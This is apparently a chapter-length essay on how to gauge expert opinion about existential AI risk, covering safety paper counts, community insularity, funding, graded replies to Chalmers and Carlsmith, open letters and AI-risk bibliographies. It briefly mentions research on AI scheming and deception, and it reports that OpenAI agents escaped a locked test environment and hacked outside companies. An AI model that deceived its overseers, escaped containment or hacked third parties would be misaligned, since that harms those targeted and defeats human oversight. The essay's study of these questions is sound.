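Separate groups can still work on the same problems, as in papers C and F. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from each field, and found that researchers in both worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warn that when two fields don't engage with each other, researchers in one can "rediscover" the other's ideas and never cite them.

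### Safety's share of conference papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) measured how fast safety research has grown. They collected 69,344 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. They used a language model to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or other, based on its title and abstract. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue.

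The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025.

The share of safety papers does not measure how widely researchers accept that AI poses an existential risk. Three topics make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), which is the largest, red-teaming (trying to make a model fail), and training models to behave as intended. A company that sells a chatbot needs all three, and a researcher can work on any of them while thinking that talk of extinction is absurd.

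Only 28 papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva and Oduro count only these 28 as the field's research on catastrophic risk, which is too strict. Another 113 papers were on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, and 37 were on agent foundations, MIRI's old subject. Including these brings the total to 178, or about 8% of safety papers. Some interpretability researchers are also motivated by existential risk but do not mention it in their abstracts.

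Agent foundations, the oldest branch of AI risk research, made up 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025. Its output barely grew, from six papers to about eight, while the field grew 38-fold. An assessor could estimate how many of the newcomers accept the older arguments by reading the introductions of a random sample of safety papers and recording which reasons the authors give and which works they cite in support.

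Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's. The two sets of labels matched for most ethics papers, but only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition of safety. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning. The division that Roytburg and Miller measured is therefore largely between ethics researchers and engineers who want models to be robust. It may be weak evidence about the people who worry about extinction.

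Silva and Oduro were mainly concerned with how safety researchers treat harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions Black communities, and only eight mention race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because they count most work on social bias as ethics. But they also give examples that do not depend on their definitions. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English. These papers presented the harm as an ethics problem, so a safety researcher who follows only safety papers could easily miss it.

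### How a community forms its knowledge

Citation networks can show that a community is separate, but not how it became so. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, who worked together at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, trace the AI safety community's separation to four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Their example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student decides to work on the problem, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers from the same forums. By then the community has supplied the student's reading, vocabulary and career plan, and many of the people whose opinions the student trusts.

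Forecasting, technical research and prizes all build on efforts to form a community. A forecast turns a vague fear into a date or a probability, which people can use to choose a career or justify a grant. Papers turn the fear into technical problems that someone with no interest in philosophy can work on. Prizes pay people to work on questions the sponsors think are important. Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, and that the community's members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

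Much of this is true of any discipline. Economists also recruit students, share a vocabulary, make forecasts and award prizes. AI safety is more unusual in how often the same small network provides the training, jobs, funding and reviewers, which matters if this overlap makes mistakes harder to catch.

### Does insularity weaken checking?

Suppose each of ten reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing an error. If they work independently, the chance that at least one will notice it is 97%. But if the error depends on an assumption all ten share, perhaps none of them will see it, and one outsider with a 30% chance would be more likely to notice it than all ten together.

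Transformer reports a warning from a group of researchers about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. They compared this research with attempts some fifty years ago to teach language to apes, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. They noted that most scheming papers came from a small, close-knit set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They argued that people who expect to find something need stricter methods, but did not say that the danger was imaginary.

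Some researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with the mainstream conferences. Even within alignment research, methods of checking may not spread well between branches. In Navaie's pilot study of alignment papers, none of those on interpretability or on training models with human feedback tested the worst case, although papers from some other branches did. The pilot covered only ten papers, so this is weak evidence.

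Defenders reply that outsiders long dismissed the subject and that the community worked on it almost alone for nearly a decade, so its members naturally talked to each other. These researchers also work in a hurry. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that three months, about the shortest wait for a conference paper, is like three years anywhere else.

The reply explains well how the isolation began, but it is less convincing as a reason for the isolation to continue, now that the main conferences accept more than a thousand safety papers a year. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities in 2023 why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. None of these reasons involves hostility from outsiders.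 The community also has dissenters. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for one popular kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed it partly on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

Unlike co-authorship, direct citations have a direction, so they could show which explanation is better. If safety papers regularly cited relevant work from other fields and those fields did not cite them back, that would support the defenders. If outsiders cited safety papers and safety researchers cited mostly one another, that would support the critics. The count would have to cover several periods and allow for the size of each field, since a large field has more to cite than a small one.

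### Shared funding

Shared funding could bias the research even if no funder asks for a particular result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 qualified researchers think AI is a serious threat to humanity, and a worried funder gives 40 of its 50 grants to people from that group. Then 80% of the funded researchers are worried, compared with 30% of all qualified researchers, although nobody has changed their mind or written anything dishonest. An outsider who reads only the funded work would think researchers are far more worried than they are.

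According to Transformer, donors with ties to effective altruism dominate AI safety funding, partly because American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment. The largest of these donors is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same donors fund several of the programmes that train new researchers, and people move between funders, evaluators and AI companies. METR, for example, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from leading AI companies. A researcher who loses the confidence of these organisations has few other places to apply.

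Funding does not always predict what researchers conclude. Open Philanthropy funded a review by Jehn and colleagues, who had all worked on catastrophic risk before. They still described the field as partly isolated and unrepresentative, and called for more research on subjects other than AI, even though AI was one of the funder's main priorities. Roytburg and Miller, who had no outside funding, reached a similar conclusion about isolation.

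The critics' communities are closed in some of the same ways. In Roytburg and Miller's network of authors, safety researchers keep to themselves slightly more than ethics researchers do (73.5% against 68.2%). But in their network of papers, which links papers that share an author, ethics is more closed than safety (61.6% against 46.5%). Group sizes affect both comparisons, and neither shows that insularity is unique to safety.

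Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in a special issue alongside other critiques of the ideas behind AI safety, including one by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces them to eugenics. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue editors' claim that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. Silva and Oduro later relied heavily on Ahmed and colleagues' paper and Gebru and Torres's for their account of where AI safety came from, although they took their definition of safety from the field's own research agendas. An assessor who is wary of safety researchers citing their friends should be equally wary of citations among these critics.

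Co-authorship cannot show whether money is as concentrated among the critics. Silva did most of the work for *Whose Safety?* on a fellowship from the organisation Black in AI Safety & Ethics, so critics too can have backers who care about the subject. An assessor could collect the funding statements from a few hundred recent papers in each community and find the smallest number of funders that accounts for half of the papers on each side. The editors' complaint about industrialists is a reason to record each author's employer as well, since a company can discourage criticism of its products from either community.

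## Reading what peers argue and sign

A citation count doesn't show whether the people who cite a work agree with it, so an assessor has to read their replies and grade them. Signatures on open letters need the same treatment, because two people can sign the same sentence for opposite reasons.

### Five grades of response

Most responses fit one of five grades. Some critics dismiss a claim without saying where the argument for it goes wrong. Others object to a specific premise and explain why it fails. Others offer a rival estimate, a different probability for the same outcome. Some accept part of the case, for example that the danger deserves research but not that it is likely. Those in the last grade endorse the main conclusion.

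A dismissal shows that the work has no standing with that critic, who may not have read it. A critic who objects to a premise usually has some respect for the work, even if the objection defeats the argument, because scholars seldom take apart an argument they think worthless. A rival estimate shows the size of a disagreement but not its cause, unless the critic breaks the number into steps. Partial acceptances are easy to miscount because each side can quote the part it likes. Even someone who endorses a paper may have reached its conclusion for different reasons and think its argument is poor.

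The assessor has to specify the claim before grading anything, because a scholar who agrees that superintelligent AI is coming may expect it to cure cancer rather than endanger humanity.

### The replies to Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, tried to bring the intelligence explosion to academic attention. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves within centuries, and that this will lead within decades to AI more intelligent than any human, and within further decades to superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as AI that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed that a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop could prevent any of these steps. He numbered his premises so that sceptics would have to say which one they rejected.

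The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 replies to Chalmers's paper on the singularity. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers sorted them by their view of the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely. About four endorsed it, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. The remaining reply, by the philosopher Richard Brown, was about consciousness.

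So 15 of the 25 were at least sympathetic, but they aren't a representative sample of academic opinion, because the editor had invited many of the contributors, including Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom and a researcher from the Singularity Institute. The sympathetic replies also contain little about danger. For example, the physicist Frank Tipler endorsed the conclusion because he thought the laws of physics made it inevitable, an argument that Chalmers doubted. Only three of the 26 replies were mainly about how to make the outcome good.

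Chalmers thought that three of the seven full sceptics engaged with his argument in detail. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. If each generation of AI is 10% better than the last, then after 25 improvements the system is about 11 times as good as the original. If the improvements shrink by a fifth each time (10%, 8%, 6.4% and so on), no system will be more than about 1.6 times as good. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal point, but he acknowledged that a critic can still doubt that such a series is possible.

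Chalmers suspected that his whole argument might depend on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He was disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it. An assessor who only counted the replies would have missed that commentators had barely tested the argument's most important premise.

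Awret, the symposium's guest editor, read some of the replies differently from Chalmers. In *Introduction* (2012), he wrote that the economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises, while Chalmers listed Hanson as a mild sceptic. Both descriptions are fair, because Hanson thought the conclusion followed from ordinary economic growth and was too weak to be interesting. Awret also thought that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander had objected to the proportionality thesis by raising diminishing returns, but Chalmers put Aleksander among the four sceptics who did not really engage. Chalmers was classifying his own critics, which is a good reason to have two outsiders classify replies separately and report how often they agree.

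### Thorstad on diminishing returns

David Thorstad, whose trouble with journals was described earlier, eventually examined the neglected premise closely in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists his paper among the sceptical analyses that find too little support for the assumptions about accelerating growth.

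Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, so keeping progress steady takes more and more effort. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow an AI that tried to improve itself, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

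Chalmers had answered part of this in advance. He thought that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed. He also argued that speed and numbers might be enough even without better designs, since a being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be far beyond us.

The chip figures support Thorstad as long as the researchers are human, since nobody can keep training 18 times as many every few decades. AI researchers can be copied, so the question becomes whether their number and speed grow faster than the problems get harder. Neither philosopher settles that, but Thorstad has the stronger case on one point, because someone who predicts an explosion should give evidence about returns, and Chalmers offered mostly intuition. Thorstad's response, which came 14 years after Chalmers's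 argument, is a clear objection to one of its premises.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

In 2003, *Futures* published Bostrom's *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to five commentators on an earlier article of his. He had claimed that machines had a substantial chance of outsmarting humans within 50 years, that the effects would be immense, and that the possibility therefore deserved serious attention. One commentator, Ellen Jenkins, agreed that it deserved attention but had objections. The same journal later told Jakub Growiec that his paper on extinction was out of scope.

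Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached far more people. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, which helped its sales but isn't evidence of its standing among specialists. The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed it for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and objected to several premises. He doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit, or that having much more of it would make a machine nearly all-powerful. He also thought Bostrom exaggerated the difficulty of giving a machine acceptable values. Davis suggested that its makers could list admirable dead people and forbid the machine to do anything they would have seriously disapproved of. It could learn their views from their biographies.

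Davis's proposal is clever and would probably give a machine a good idea of what people disapprove of, but Bostrom was worried about getting the machine to care. Davis's other objections are harder to answer, and defenders of Bostrom's book still argue about them.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, dismissed worries about killer robots by comparing them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison relies on an unstated premise that dangerous AI was a very long way off.

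### Carlsmith and his reviewers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. This made it much easier to see where people disagree.

- **Feasibility (65%):** people can build AI that plans, understands its strategic situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks.
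- **Incentives (80%):** they have strong reasons to do so.
- **Difficulty (40%):** building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look worth using.
- **Serious failure (65%):** some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
- **Disempowerment (40%):** the problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
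- **Catastrophe (95%):** that loss is an existential catastrophe.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, then asked a range of people to review the draft and give their own numbers. According to the instructions, reproduced in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), Carlsmith would normally see reviewers' answers, but they could send private comments separately. Twelve reviews are public, and an economist declined to publish a thirteenth.

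| Reviewer | Overall chance | Where the reviewer differed most from Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, MIRI | over 77% | Merged the later steps; expects society to respond badly even to clear warnings |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | 65% | Disempowerment (95%), difficulty (75%) |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 30% | Disempowerment (80%), difficulty (75%) |
| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 12% | Difficulty (65%) |
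| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 9% | Difficulty (70%), but incentives only 50% |
| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 3.5% | Serious failure (40%) |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 2% | Feasibility (10%) |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Serious failure (10%) |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, researcher | 0.5% | Feasibility (25%), disempowerment (20%), catastrophe (50%) |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 0.4% | Feasibility (30%), difficulty (15%) |
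| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | Disempowerment (far below 1%) |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002% | Difficulty (0.1%), disempowerment (0.5%) |

The estimates show no consensus, since the highest is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3%, close to Carlsmith's estimate. Most of the gap between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two premises, difficulty and disempowerment. With Carlsmith's figures for those two and his own for the rest, Thorstad would have reached about 0.7%.

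Soares and Kokotajlo complained that multiplying many premises pushes estimates down. If six premises each deserve 90% but a cautious reviewer gives each 80%, the result is 26% instead of 53%. Kokotajlo's own six figures multiply to 44%, and he gave 65% overall partly to correct for this. Soares also thought the argument was the wrong way round, because humanity needs many things to go right to survive. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers implied only 0.4%, and said he would have guessed a couple of per cent. A reviewer's estimate can therefore change fivefold with the method, so it makes sense to ask for a direct overall guess as well as an estimate for each premise.

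People who believe in the danger can be dismissive too. In the same discussion, one commenter laughed at Thorstad's figure and suggested training in estimating probabilities. Another pointed out that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle. The better question is whether Thorstad's reasons support so small a number. He wanted a positive argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and he doubted that any loss of control would be permanent. Those are good reasons to lower an estimate, but lowering it to one in a thousand for difficulty takes great confidence.

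The twelve reviewers were not a representative sample, and several worked in or near the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000, about $11,000 per forecaster, to have 21 superforecasters review the report. Their median estimate of the overall risk in May 2023 was 1%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to feasibility (80%), incentives (90%) and difficulty (58%), and much lower ones to serious failure (25%), disempowerment (5%) and catastrophe (40%). They expected people to build powerful systems that are hard to align, but their overall estimate was low because they also expected people to notice and fix the failures.

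Carlsmith did not change his mind much. He had read the superforecasters' reasons and found them unpersuasive, was unsure how far to trust their record on questions that take decades to resolve, and already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He had also already raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022. According to Carlsmith's CV, Oxford University Press published a version of the argument in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad co-edited the book, so he evidently thought the argument was worth publishing even though he had put the probability of its conclusion at one in five million.

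### Bengio's answers and LeCun's case

Yoshua Bengio wrote out his answers to sceptics in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, and began by saying that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. Bengio also offered a formula so that people could say which part of his reasoning they rejected:

risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI cheaply enough for a midsize company to afford. B is the chance that someone will then tell it to do something catastrophic, and C is the chance that someone will carelessly make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences will protect us. With 50% for A, 30% for B, 40% for C and 80% for D, the risk is 5.8%. This calculation treats B and C as independent. If the same reckless people would do both, the risk could be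 as low as 4%.

Bengio replied that he used to share the objection that nobody could have written safety rules for aircraft before the Wright brothers, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. He had cut his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. He answered the objection that a superhuman AI would understand our values by saying that it might understand what we want without doing it, which is also the standard answer to Davis.

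Yann LeCun thinks the existential risk from AI is overstated and manageable. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his case into premises. He says superintelligence will arrive gradually, not as a single event in which one machine takes over. Engineers will first build systems as smart as a cat and then work upwards, adding guardrails as they go. He also expects many groups to be building AI at the same time, so if some systems go rogue, the good ones can be used against them.

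Despite their public quarrel, Bengio agrees that slow progress would give people a chance to adapt and that safe AI could help defend against rogue AI. But he fears that someone will find an improvement that produces a sudden jump in ability, and he points out that defenders need AI they can trust before they can use it. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how large each advance will be and whether safety will keep up.

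Events up to late 2026 partly support each of them. No single machine has taken over, and ability has grown through a long series of models from competing companies, as LeCun expected. The guardrails have worked less well. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. People contained the damage, which fits LeCun's view that mistakes can be corrected along the way, but his argument depends on people making those corrections before the next, more capable system arrives.

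### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with current techniques will kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates their argument as four claims that must all be true for it to hold. One is that current techniques can reach superintelligence. Another is that people get no second try after the first fatal failure, because it would cause extinction and the system will hide its aims until people have lost control.

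El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tests the book against the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. He also blames a speculative investment bubble for inflating the story. His use of evidence is a strength, but the record is a weak test of the claim about finality, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that lethal misalignment would stay hidden until too late. El Louadi could fairly answer that a theory that explains away the lack of evidence is hard to test. Milder signs that both sides accept as relevant, such as systems that deceive their testers, are more useful evidence.

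Kraus (2025) also disputes premises in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and concludes, as the title indicates, that the book has proved less than it claims. Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, partly accepts the book's case: "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He places himself between the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the book the most important of the decade, and the *New York Times*, which likened it to Scientology.

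Clara Collier is the hardest reviewer to grade because she takes the danger seriously but criticises the book's argument. In *More Was Possible*, she calls the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, and says that some of its examples don't quite make sense and that they never fully explain their premises. A single grade would wrongly list her as either a supporter of the book or a sceptic about AI risk. The assessor should give one grade for her view of the conclusion and another for her view of the argument. This is worth doing for every review, because critics who share an author's conclusion have no obvious motive to find fault with the reasoning.

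Huntington (2026) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the journal *Family Medicine* and found its tone "not shrill". A review by a physician is evidence that the subject has spread well beyond computer science, though not that the book's technical claims are sound. The book's website has praise from Tegmark and the economist Ben Bernanke, but the promoters chose these endorsements, so they can't show how reviewers were divided.

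### When capable AI was remote

Many older objections assumed that capable AI was far away. Aleksander made this point against Chalmers, who himself said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Ng's joke about Mars rested entirely on that assumption. By late 2026, AI agents carry out long technical projects with little help. Axios reports that Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. People still direct the research, so the fully automatic self-improvement that El Louadi looked for has not arrived, but calling it a problem for another century is no longer reasonable.

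An assessor can update old estimates by changing the answer on feasibility and keeping the others. If feasibility were certain, Wallace's 2% would become 17%, Aschenbrenner's 0.5% would become 2%, and Garfinkel's 0.4% would become 1.4%. Doubt that such AI would arrive soon therefore explains most of Wallace's low estimate but only a small part of the other two. Aschenbrenner later revised his view of timing, and by 2024 he was arguing that AI as capable as people could plausibly arrive by 2027. But his main objection had been that rivals, security measures and other AI systems would keep a misaligned system in check, much as other countries restrain a hostile power.

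Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers who answered the 2023 statement on extinction, made several objections that don't depend on timing. They point out that AI relies on people to mine metals, run power stations and build chips, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive. That would change only if machines ran the whole supply chain, and people would have a chance to intervene at each step towards this. Robotics has lagged behind software, which supports their argument, though a company or government could choose to automate each step for profit.

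They also compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty is decisive however small its probability. This is a good reply to someone who argues from a tiny chance of extinction, but not to the many surveyed researchers who put the chance at 10%. They suspect that most AI researchers don't believe in the danger, because researchers who did would want research stopped or tightly controlled. That inference was already doubtful, since people may keep building something they fear if they expect rivals to build it anyway. It became weaker in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for help preparing to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

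Richards and colleagues accept some research on low-probability extinction events. Their strongest point is that laws, grants and researchers' time are limited, and that rules written for a future superintelligence may be badly suited to surveillance or fraud. This would still be true if superintelligence were five years away, although the case for giving it attention would then be stronger.

### What a signature commits someone to

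In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander listed prominent AI researchers who had spoken about the danger. Krakovna (2015) quotes his criteria in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Everyone on the list had to be a leading researcher in AI or machine learning who had made several strong statements supporting "some kind of view" about an approaching singularity, extreme risk, or both. Researchers could qualify even if they looked forward to superintelligence or had said only that the risk deserved study. The list showed that some serious researchers cared about the risk, but it couldn't show how many did, because Alexander picked people for their views.

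Alexander also noticed that believers and sceptics recommended almost the same thing. Both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban. They differed in tone and in how soon they expected powerful AI. Signatories of later statements asked for much more, and for different things.

| Statement | What a signer says | What a signer need not think |
|---|---|---|
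| Extinction, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | That extinction is likely, or that any particular policy would help |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Companies should stop pursuing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | That it would cause extinction |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government should support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development | That anyone should slow down now |
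| Against Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic is not a safe AI company | That AI is dangerous |

The 2023 statement says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it without hesitation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) nevertheless cites its hundreds of signers in support of a "broad consensus in the field" about catastrophe from misaligned AI. The statement names no cause, so people who worry only about terrorists using AI could also sign it, and hundreds of signatures can't establish a consensus in a field with tens of thousands of researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes more modestly that warnings from so many leading experts, many of them independent of industry,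 deserve to be taken seriously, and the statement does support that.

The 2025 statement is stronger because its signers ask companies to stop. Fortune (2025) quotes Bengio's reasons for supporting it, which include misaligned AI, malicious use and the public's right to a say in its future. The list of names doesn't show whether a signer expected extinction or cared only about the public having a say. The signers also included Prince Harry and Richard Branson, so an assessor interested in expert opinion would need to exclude the celebrities first.

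*Pacing the Frontier* is more informative about the industry, because everyone who signed it worked at an AI company. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its central request, for the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the list saved on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Across all companies, 267 signers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their expertise. Carlsmith and Nanda both signed, though neither had put the risk above 10% when the reviews were done, so a signature doesn't show that the signer thinks disaster is probable. Seventy signers left comments, and an assessor will learn more from reading and grading those than from the total number of signatures.

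The Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Its organisers complain that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Safety researchers can sign because they believe the warnings and object to the racing. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, also signed, and can do so because they think the warnings are hypocritical or overblown. The signatories include Tegmark and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced.

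## Compiling a bibliography of AI danger

People can only assess works that somebody has found, and most start from a bibliography that somebody else made. The compiler decides which works belong to the subject, and later readers inherit those choices, often without knowing it.

### What a compiler has to decide

The compiler should first decide who will use the list. A newcomer may want 20 good introductions, while a historian wants obscure early warnings and a funder wants everything an institute has produced.

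The next choice is how bad an outcome must be for work on it to be included. Baum's *Bibliography* (2011) covered events that would "significantly harm or even end civilization at the global scale". A year later, Luke Muehlhauser modeled his list on Baum's but included only events that could end civilization. Researchers at Georgetown University chose a definition of AI safety that covers more than existential risk, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that this definition yielded about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, including groups of papers on gender bias and algorithmic fairness. At two minutes an abstract, one person would need about 1,000 hours to check them all.

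A compiler also has to specify how much of a work must be about the danger, or every AI paper with one sentence about it in the introduction will qualify. Compilers also differ in the types of source they include. AI Impacts has listed an individual comment on LessWrong, while others search only databases of journal articles.

A bibliography also needs rules for languages and dates. The Georgetown figures come from software that classified only English-language articles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools*. The Observatory found Chinese organisations less prominent in safety than in other AI research, but some of that gap may exist because the software left out papers in Chinese.

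A compiler can include critics' work in the main list, list it separately, or leave it out. Chronological order shows how an argument developed, while alphabetical order helps readers find a particular author. *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, a reading list on human-compatible AI, sorts works by topic and gives each a priority from 1 to 5, which helps students with limited time. The compiler should also say who can propose corrections, who will decide on them, and when the next revision is due.

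### The 2012 bibliography

"AI Risk Bibliography 2012" lists 89 works. Muehlhauser compiled it for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, which still includes it among its working papers. He generally chose works that analyzed at length how likely AI was to end civilization, or what to do about it, but made exceptions for some of the earliest sources. He left out most work on machine ethics (how to make machines behave morally) that didn't explicitly treat AI as an existential risk. The entries are in chronological order, starting with "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper article that Samuel Butler published in 1863.

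Muehlhauser had first posted a version listing 82 works, *AI risk bibliography (draft)* (2012), on LessWrong. The table sorts those 82 works by where they appeared or were due to appear.

| Where the work appeared | Works |
|---|---|
| Journals | 16 |
| Conferences | 14 |
| Chapters in edited collections | 12 |
| Authors' own books, or chapters from them | 12 |
| The Singularity Institute's own reports and web pages | 8 |
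| Magazines, newspapers and newsletters | 6 |
| *Dynamical Psychology*, an online journal on Ben Goertzel's website | 4 |
| Other websites, lectures and manuscripts | 10 |

Journals, conferences and edited collections account for 42 works, just over half. The 16 journal articles exclude four pieces in *Dynamical Psychology*, which AI researcher Goertzel wrote or co-wrote and published on his own site. Counting it as an ordinary journal would raise the total to 20. Of the 16, five were still forthcoming and another five were David Chalmers's paper on the singularity and replies to it, leaving six other published articles from a century and a half.

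The institute's own work makes up a large part of the draft. MIRI's current publication list includes 20 of the 82 works (24%). Another five are by Muehlhauser, Kaj Sotala and Bill Hibbard, who were all staff or associates by the end of 2012, which brings the total to 25 (30%). But Hibbard wrote his three between 2001 and 2005, when he was a critic of the institute.

An institute that lists its own papers so often may be promoting itself, or may have been one of the few places that worked on the subject. The best check is a list by someone else. In AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022), five of the 19 works (26%) are by MIRI's researchers or record discussions with them, about the same share as ten years earlier. The check isn't fully independent, because Grace, the list's main author, wrote several technical reports for MIRI between 2013 and 2015.

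### From the draft to the final version

For the final version, Muehlhauser added eight works and removed one. Two of the additions were by sceptical outsiders. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in 2010 that hopes and fears about AI resemble belief in an apocalypse. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, replied to Chalmers that intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings, so an isolated machine could not become superintelligent. The other six were by Whitby, Gubrud, Miller, Müller, Pearce and Muehlhauser himself.

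Muehlhauser had asked readers what he had missed, but the comments preserved with *AI risk bibliography (draft)* name none of these eight works. One reader asked why there was no link to the draft of a chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, found a link for a paper by Robin Hanson, and noticed that Muehlhauser had not linked to his own paper either. The new titles must have reached Muehlhauser some other way, such as by email or through further reading. When a compiler credits each correction to the person who suggested it, readers can see who influenced the list.

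The work that disappeared was "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. It clearly met the rule, and another chapter by Muehlhauser for the same book stayed in, so he probably left it out by accident. Comparing the two versions line by line would have caught the omission.

Neither version includes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning or Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*. Both also lack "Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence", a 2010 paper by seven of the institute's own researchers. The institute had good reason to include its own paper, so at least some of the omissions are oversights.

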